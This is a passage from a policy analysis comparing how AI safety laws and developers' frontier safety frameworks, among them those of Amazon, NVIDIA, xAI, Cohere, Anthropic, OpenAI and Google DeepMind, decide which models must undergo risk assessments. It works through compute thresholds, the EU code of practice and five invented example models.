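New York's location requirement probably excludes few important models, because a model that customers use in the state is operating there. The law also covers a model that a company develops in New York and never releases.

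### The EU's presumption and code of practice

The EU's AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act links this risk to capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models, which is nearly the wording of the Seoul commitments. It also presumes that a model has systemic risk if its compute exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A developer of such a model is therefore covered by default even if it trails the leaders, and it would have to argue that the extra rules shouldn't apply.

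The Act's general duties don't specify exactly when to test a model. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a schedule. The code is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the Act.

A company that signs the chapter promises three kinds of assessment:

- **Full assessment before release.** Before placing a model on the EU market, the company identifies and analyses the risks and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. It may reuse parts of earlier assessments that still apply.
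- **Lighter checks at trigger points.** The company runs cheaper tests throughout a model's life, at points that it might define by time, training compute, stage of development or the tools it gives the model. It must explain its choice of trigger points in its framework.
- **Updates.** The company reports on each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these rules. It updates the report on its most capable models at least every six months.

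The six-month rule applies to a company's own most capable models, so a company behind the industry frontier still has to update its reports. It can skip an update if the model hasn't changed since the last report or if the company will release a more capable one within a month.

A company must also update the report sooner if it has reason to think its case for accepting the risks no longer holds, for example because further training has greatly improved the model. Before releasing such a change that it made itself, the company must finish a full assessment. This is close to Google DeepMind's current rule for later versions, except that the AI Office sees the resulting report.

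Signatories agree to develop, sell or use a model only if they find its risks acceptable. This includes internal use, although the fixed deadline for a full assessment is the model's release.

### "Similarly safe or safer" models

Samwald and colleagues reduce some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the company already understands. The older model must first qualify as a "safe reference model", which means meeting three conditions:

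- It was on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025, or it has had a full assessment that found its risks acceptable and the AI Office has the report.
- The company knows enough about its design, abilities and safeguards. The code assumes this for the company's own models, and for other models if the company has all the information a full assessment would need, including the weights.
- The company has no other reason to think the risks are unacceptable.

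The company then compares the new model with the reference model:

- It must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm.
- The new model must score no higher on any of the relevant light benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard small gains that don't materially increase the risk.
- The company must not know of any difference between the models that could materially increase the risk.

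A company makes the comparison separately for each risk, so a model can qualify for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks. Requiring every score to be no higher also avoids the main weakness of Anthropic's old weighted average, which could hide a large gain in one field.

Amazon's published scores show how strict the comparison is. If Amazon used Nova Premier as the reference for Nova 2.0 Lite, it could argue that the newer model's five-point gain on hazardous chemistry knowledge was minor. The gain on unguided security challenges would be harder to dismiss, although the newer model solved only three more of the 40 challenges.

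If a model qualifies, the company doesn't have to commission outside evaluators or give them free access to the model after release. It can also skip the six-monthly updates if the model qualifies for every risk the company has identified, and it doesn't have to publish a summary of the report. The company still has to do its own full assessment before release. These exemptions mostly reduce outside checking, so they depend on the company making the comparison honestly.

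The condition for older models is the weakest. xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025 without a model card, but its release date alone satisfies the first condition. xAI itself would judge whether the other two conditions are met. If a reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or meet the duties it skipped.

Unlike G42, a signatory to the code could rarely use a rival's closed model as its reference, because it wouldn't have the weights. The code does use an industry comparison for security, exempting a model from its protections against theft if the model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This exemption makes sense because a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model.

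### Where Amazon, NVIDIA, xAI and Cohere stand

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon and Cohere among the signatories. It lists xAI as signing only the safety and security chapter, and it doesn't list NVIDIA. TechInformed reported that xAI had criticized the rest of the code for "overreach" and that Meta had refused to sign any of it.

| | Revenue above $500 million? | Has trained a model above 10²⁶? | Code of practice |
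|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | Unclear | Signed |
| NVIDIA | Yes | Unclear | Not signed |
| xAI | Yes, with affiliates | Probably | Signed the safety and security chapter only |
| Cohere | Probably not | Almost certainly not | Signed, though its duties under the safety chapter are unclear |

Amazon easily exceeds California's revenue threshold but doesn't appear to have published the training compute of its Nova models. If any of them used more than 10²⁶ operations, California's law covers it whether or not Amazon calls it a frontier model. Amazon would then need to publish a framework that addresses internal use, which its 2025 document barely mentions. The EU's compute threshold is lower, so Amazon's largest models are more likely to fall under the AI Act.

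If Amazon fine-tuned another company's model, the result could fall outside both the clause in Amazon's own framework and the state laws. Amazon probably wouldn't be a frontier developer for that model in California, because the state's definition depends on how much compute the company itself used, and fine-tuning usually takes a small fraction of the compute used to train the original model.

NVIDIA's definition of a frontier model is the furthest from the law's, because it covers only a model that outperforms every other. Under California law, a general-purpose NVIDIA model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations is a frontier model even if other models are better. NVIDIA would then have to adopt capability thresholds, which its current framework lacks. NVIDIA has said that it isn't developing frontier models, but it was using its own definition, so the statement doesn't show whether its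 models exceed either compute threshold.

The AI Act still applies to NVIDIA even though it hasn't signed the code. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), companies that don't sign must show by other means that they comply, for instance by comparing their measures with the code's. They may also get more requests for information and for access to their models.

The Nemotron models that NVIDIA built on Meta's Llama weights are harder to classify. Under an Illinois Senate amendment, the original developer would not have been responsible for versions that an unaffiliated company made, and that company would have been responsible only if it met the definition itself. The enacted definitions don't include this wording. Under them, as in California, NVIDIA would probably have to use more than 10²⁶ operations of its own to become the frontier developer of a Llama-based model.

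xAI is probably above both the compute and revenue thresholds. The revenue test includes companies under common control, and Elon Musk also controls SpaceX, whose revenue is many times the threshold. xAI hasn't confirmed in its framework how much compute its models used, but it adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk in December 2025, which suggests it expected the law to apply.

xAI's legal duties also cover points that its June 2026 framework leaves open. The framework doesn't define "frontier", but xAI can't use that to exclude a smaller Grok model that is above the compute threshold. By signing the safety chapter, xAI has agreed to do a full assessment before placing each new model on the EU market, not only once a year. If it treats Grok 4.6 as an update to Grok 4.5, it must still do a full assessment before release when the changes could materially undermine its earlier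 case for accepting the risks.

**Cohere** is much smaller than the other three and probably falls below the revenue line. Its Command A+ model is almost certainly below the American compute line of 10²⁶ operations and probably below the EU's line of 10²⁵. By a common rule of thumb, pretraining takes about six operations per active parameter for each token. Command A+ uses 25 billion parameters at a time, so each token takes about 1.5 × 10¹¹ operations. Cohere would have needed about 670 trillion tokens to reach the American line, or 67 trillion to reach the EU's. Developers that publish their token counts usually report tens of trillions. The EU comparison is less certain because the estimate leaves out reinforcement learning.

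Cohere's signature doesn't establish whether the safety chapter covers Command A+. A company with no systemic-risk model, and no plans for one, can sign the chapter voluntarily, but it must then specify which of its models the chapter will cover. The Commission's public list doesn't show whether Cohere did this. If it didn't, neither the laws nor Cohere's own framework would require it to test Command A+ for catastrophic abilities, even though anyone can download the model's weights.

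OpenAI wrote its separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet these laws. xAI revised its existing framework, and Amazon, NVIDIA and Cohere don't appear to have published a separate one. Amazon could still have written one for Europe without publishing it, because signatories must give their framework to the AI Office but have to publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. California requires large developers to publish their frameworks, though they can remove trade secrets and security details.

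### The case against compute lines

A fixed compute threshold becomes less accurate as methods and budgets change. The lead drafters of the safety chapter raised this problem in a statement on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website's *AI Act Documents* page. They had assumed that the systemic-risk rules would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. They wrote that the 10²⁵ threshold may have been appropriate when it applied to a handful of models, but might soon stop serving its purpose.

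As budgets grow, more models exceed the compute threshold, including some far from the best. Better methods also let developers build a dangerous model with less compute. The table assumes that the leading developer starts with a training run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations. It also assumes that compute and efficiency each triple every year, which is Anthropic's example of ordinary progress.

| Year | Leader's training run | Compute needed to match the leader's model from year 0 | Laws that cover the matching model by compute |
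|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁶ | EU and the three states |
| 1 | 6 × 10²⁶ | 6.7 × 10²⁵ | EU only |
| 2 | 1.8 × 10²⁷ | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | EU only |
| 3 | 5.4 × 10²⁷ | 7.4 × 10²⁴ | None |

If the year-0 model could help a novice make a biological weapon, a developer could build an equally dangerous one a year later that didn't meet the states' definition. One built after three years would also be below the EU's threshold. The EU could still cover that model based on its capabilities, but by then it would be well behind the most advanced models.

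Distillation can have the same effect much sooner, because a developer might train the student with a hundredth of the teacher's compute. The state definitions count modifications to an earlier model, but a student trained from scratch on the teacher's answers is probably a new model, so the teacher's compute wouldn't count. New York's original rule covered such students if they cost enough to make. Without it, the states depend on developers to include distilled models voluntarily.

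### What outsiders can check

The main argument for compute thresholds is that they leave the company less room for judgment. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model without having defined that term, whereas it is a question of fact whether a model was trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether a company can tell in advance that the law covers it and whether anyone other than the developer can verify this.

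The public can currently verify a model's training compute only roughly. None of the three states requires developers to include it in their public reports. Outsiders can estimate it when a company publishes a model's size, as Cohere did, but not when the company keeps the design secret. Illinois will give auditors access to the records they need, but only at companies that already accept that they are large frontier developers. New York's public list may help more because it will show which companies have registered, so people can ask why if Amazon or NVIDIA is missing.

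A compute threshold works better alongside another test. A legislature could pair it with a comparison of models' abilities in each risk area, as Meta did in its 2026 framework. Companies would still have some discretion over the comparison.

California's Department of Technology must recommend changes that keep the definition on models "at the frontier", which probably means raising the compute threshold as training runs grow. A higher threshold would spare smaller companies, as the legislature intended, but it would also exempt models as dangerous as those the law covers today. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models behind the frontier may eventually pose significant catastrophic risk, and that it may need another law to address them.

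## The same five models under each framework

Some of these models now fall under the law, but the developers' own frameworks still contain most of the detailed promises about testing. The scope clauses are easiest to compare by applying them to the same five invented models:

- **Model A** is far better than anything its developer has made before, but six months behind the industry's best. The developer plans to release it to the public.
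- **Model B** is better than every other model in the world, and is also for public release.
- **Model C** is a small model that the developer distilled from B, after assessing and releasing B.
- **Model D** is exactly as strong as B, which in this case belongs to a rival. Only the company's own staff will use it.
- **Model E** is an update to a released model and keeps the same name. It is the third small gain since the last full assessment.

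In this table, each of seven developers hypothetically builds all five models, and each model is a separate case. The table shows what each current framework clearly requires by the time the model is released, put to internal use or updated. It leaves out legal duties, reviews due later, and tests that a developer only says it "may" run. If the answer depends on something the developer hasn't defined, the cell reads "text does not say".

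Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer prescribes a fixed set of tests, so Anthropic's published risk analysis counts as a full assessment. NVIDIA's design-stage risk rating counts as a preliminary assessment, and its detailed risk assessment counts as a full one.

| | A: own best, six months behind | B: new industry best | C: small model distilled from B | D: equal to B, internal only | E: third small update |
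|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Text does not say | Full assessment | Text does not say | Text does not say | None |
| NVIDIA | Preliminary assessment | Full assessment | Preliminary assessment | Text does not say | Text does not say |
| Cohere | None | None | None | None | None |
| xAI | Preliminary assessment | Preliminary assessment | Preliminary assessment | Text does not say | Text does not say |
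| Anthropic | Full assessment | Full assessment | None | Text does not say | Text does not say |
| OpenAI | Preliminary assessment | Preliminary assessment | Text does not say | Text does not say | Text does not say |
| Google DeepMind | Text does not say | Full assessment | Text does not say | Text does not say | Preliminary assessment |

Of the 35 cells, 5 are full assessments, 8 are preliminary assessments, 7 are "none" and 15 are "text does not say". The developers therefore clearly promise some assessment in 13 cases. If they chose to test in every unclear case, the number would be 28.

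Seven of the 20 cells for Amazon, NVIDIA, Cohere and xAI are unclear, compared with 8 of the 15 for the other three developers. Having fewer unclear cells doesn't make the narrow frameworks safer. Cohere's row, for example, has none because Cohere has plainly chosen not to test for catastrophic abilities.

The count covers only what the developers wrote, and their practice can differ. Amazon says in its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a set of answers published by the OECD, that it evaluates its Nova models against its framework's thresholds, so in practice it would probably test Model A. Amazon has also run tests that its framework doesn't mention. Krishna and colleagues used pictures of the structures of 105 chemicals to check whether Nova 2.0 Lite would give dangerous help when a user supplied an image. A developer can also do less than it wrote, as xAI did when it missed its own deadline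 for a new framework in 2025.

### The surprising cells

None of the seven developers clearly promises to assess Model D before their own staff start using it, although D is as strong as the best model on the market. Amazon schedules its two main evaluations "prior to deployment" and doesn't specify whether internal use counts as deployment. Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's rules for internal models depend on the danger a model poses, so D's general ability doesn't determine whether they apply. OpenAI's cell would change if the company added its November rules on internal deployment to its framework.

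Model D only equals its rival, so it isn't a frontier model by NVIDIA's definition. NVIDIA's general process would still rate it if it were a product, but Simkin and colleagues don't say whether a model that NVIDIA never sells or releases counts as a product.

For Model B, OpenAI and xAI clearly promise only a preliminary assessment. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can stop after the automated tests. xAI has to evaluate the model before public release, but if it finished its yearly full assessment a week earlier, the next one isn't due for 51 weeks. Both companies would probably do much more for a model that set a new industry best.

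Anthropic is the only developer that clearly has to do a full assessment of Model A, because it compares the model with its own earlier ones. NVIDIA's preliminary assessment of Model A is less informative than OpenAI's or xAI's, because NVIDIA's staff rate the design without testing what the model can do. Simkin and colleagues acknowledge that this simplified rating has "known challenges around reliability", but they consider it a better guide to risk than training compute.

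Anthropic has no obligations for Model C at release because it has already analysed Model B, which is stronger. Its next Risk Report must cover Model C, but that report could be almost seven months away.

Only Google DeepMind clearly has to check Model E, because its comparison adds up small gains. Anthropic's comparison could also require a check, but the company gives no figure for a "significant" total. NVIDIA repeats its assessment when a product meets "pre-defined thresholds", such as a significant modification, but its framework doesn't define them. Amazon considers each update separately.

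### What still binds for Model A

Amazon, NVIDIA and Cohere are much more likely to build Model A than Model B, and xAI probably is too. NVIDIA already has a similar model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, which it released with open weights on 4 June 2026 and describes as a "frontier-scale" language model (NVIDIA, 2026). NVIDIA says it developed the model between December 2025 and April 2026, a few months after it published a framework in which it wrote that it had no frontier models under development. Both descriptions can be true, since a model can be as large as the leading ones without outperforming them all. But a customer who read only the product page might reasonably assume that NVIDIA's commitments for frontier models apply to the model.

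The table shows what remains of the four main promises when one of these companies releases Model A.

| | Test | Safeguard | Hold back | Publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Only if Amazon considers A a frontier model | If Amazon finds that A has reached a threshold | If A has reached a threshold, until safeguards are in place | Only if Amazon considers A a frontier model |
| NVIDIA | A risk rating and unspecified testing | Engineers choose the controls | No stated condition | Yes, in a model card |
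| Cohere | For quality, security and everyday harms | For the same risks | Only if A is significantly worse than earlier models | Yes, in model documentation |
| xAI | Yes, before public release | Yes, without a fixed standard | Yes, without a fixed standard | No promise in the framework |

Amazon promises to test frontier models and publish information about the tests, but it promises safeguards when "an Amazon model" reaches a threshold, without the word "frontier". The broader wording usually makes little difference, because Amazon would normally learn that a model had reached a threshold from its tests of frontier models. But if outside researchers found that a model had reached a threshold and convinced Amazon, the company would have to add safeguards even if it had never considered the model a frontier model.

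Simkin and colleagues commit NVIDIA to "comprehensive testing" for systemic risks before public deployment. They don't limit this to frontier models, but they don't name the tests or set a pass mark. They consider it infeasible to enforce specific controls across all of NVIDIA's models, so engineering teams "are permitted to" add whichever controls suit their product. NVIDIA's risk teams have the authority to intervene in launch decisions, but Simkin and colleagues don't state any result that would require those teams to stop a launch. Taking a model off the market "can be considered" as a last resort, but that wouldn't help much with a downloadable model like Nemotron 3 Ultra.

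NVIDIA's broadest promise is to publish all the relevant data from its risk evaluation in its model cards, whether or not the model is at the frontier. Readers of a card would learn what NVIDIA had tested, and could notice if it had run no dangerous-capability tests.

All of Cohere's promises apply in full to Model A, but they cover only ordinary failures. A model so much better than its predecessors would probably pass the regression test easily. Cohere also supports customers who want to run additional tests before they launch a product. A bank could therefore test whether Model A helps with cyberattacks and decide not to use it, but Cohere could still sell the model to others.

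xAI keeps more of its promises for Model A than the other three, as long as the model is a Grok model. It must evaluate the model, reduce the risks and proceed only if it finds them acceptable. Without a published standard, however, nobody outside xAI can tell whether "acceptable" means the same thing for this model as for the previous one. xAI's promise of model cards is on a separate web page, which it can change without revising the framework.

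### Definitions, undefined terms and optional verbs

A framework's commitment can fail to cover a model because a definition excludes the model, a term is undefined, or the verb makes the commitment optional. Each problem needs a different fix.

**A definition** excludes a model openly. Anyone who reads NVIDIA's framework can work out in advance that Model A isn't a frontier model, and a customer or regulator can object before NVIDIA builds it. The seven "none" cells are also open exclusions, because the wording either leaves the model out or requires nothing. Fixing a definition means changing the policy, and small changes may not be enough. If NVIDIA restored the word "match" from the Seoul definition, Model D would become a frontier model, but Model A would still come six months too late to qualify.

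Thirteen of the fifteen unclear cells depend on a missing definition or comparison, including what Amazon means by "frontier" and how much better a model must be for Anthropic to call it "significantly" more capable. When a term is undefined, the developer decides whether it covers a model, and may not decide until testing has become inconvenient. A developer could settle most of these cases with little effort by publishing a list of its covered models and updating it with each release.

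A precise definition isn't always better, though. NVIDIA defines "frontier model" more exactly than Amazon does, but its definition excludes far more models. Amazon's vague wording let its staff include Nova 2.0 Lite, which an exact comparison with the industry's best models would probably have excluded. Vague terms work reasonably well while the people applying them want to test their models, but if that changes, outsiders have little basis for objecting.

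If a developer writes that it "may" evaluate a model, the framework still covers that model but doesn't require the evaluation. xAI lists four events after which it "may" run smaller evaluations: an updated model, a serious incident, a new use that materially increases risk, and a reason to think its case for accepting the risks has changed. If xAI wrote "will" instead, Model E would clearly get a preliminary assessment.

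xAI also uses "may" in its plans for emergencies. If it finds that keeping a system running would "materially and unjustifiably increase the likelihood of a risk", it "may" shut the system down temporarily. There is a case for some discretion, since a sudden shutdown could harm people who rely on the system, and a narrower fix might be enough. But xAI could keep that discretion and still promise either to shut the system down or to explain publicly why it hadn't.

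### How independent reviewers treat scope

Independent reviews mostly cover what a framework contains, and much less how many models it applies to. METR compared twelve frameworks on nine elements, such as capability thresholds and security for model weights, but none of the nine is the set of covered models. The closest is the timing and frequency of evaluations, which METR found in every framework except those of NVIDIA, Cohere and xAI, so this element reflects part of the problem. But METR records only whether an element is present and doesn't score the frameworks, so a narrow scope can't count against them.

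The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce risks from AI, grades companies in its AI Safety Index. One part of the index, *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), looks at one leading model from each of eight companies, such as GPT-5 for OpenAI and Grok 4 for xAI. Amazon, NVIDIA and Cohere are not among the eight. This design rewards thorough tests of a flagship model but can't show whether a company also tests its smaller, internal or updated models. The institute uses "scope" to mean the dangers that evaluations test for.

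In one entry relevant to updates, the institute notes that a company ran its final tests on the version of the model it released. Checking for this would catch a developer that tested one version and released another, but not one that released Model E months later.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) advised Anthropic to restore its commitments to pause and to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones. None of its four recommendations concerns which models the policy covers. The advice on thresholds would help settle that if Anthropic also put a number on "significantly more capable".

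SaferAI rates the maturity of developers' risk management, and Simkin and colleagues cite its rating method in their account of NVIDIA's five risk levels. Maturity mainly means how well a company finds, measures and controls risks. A company could do this well for a very small set of models, so a narrow scope doesn't necessarily lower its rating.

Reviewers who discuss a single framework in prose have paid more attention to scope. AI Lab Watch objected that xAI's August 2025 version didn't clarify whether "deployment" meant internal or external use. GovAI noticed a second scope clause in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic must commission an outside review of a risk report only if the model is "highly capable" (a very high bar, according to GovAI) and Anthropic has "significantly redacted" the report. Model A would get a published analysis under that version but probably no outside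 review.

A reviewer could measure a framework's scope directly by comparing the models a company has released with those it has reported testing. For Amazon, a fair comparison would start with the models released after its framework, and would show whether the company interprets "new frontier models" broadly.
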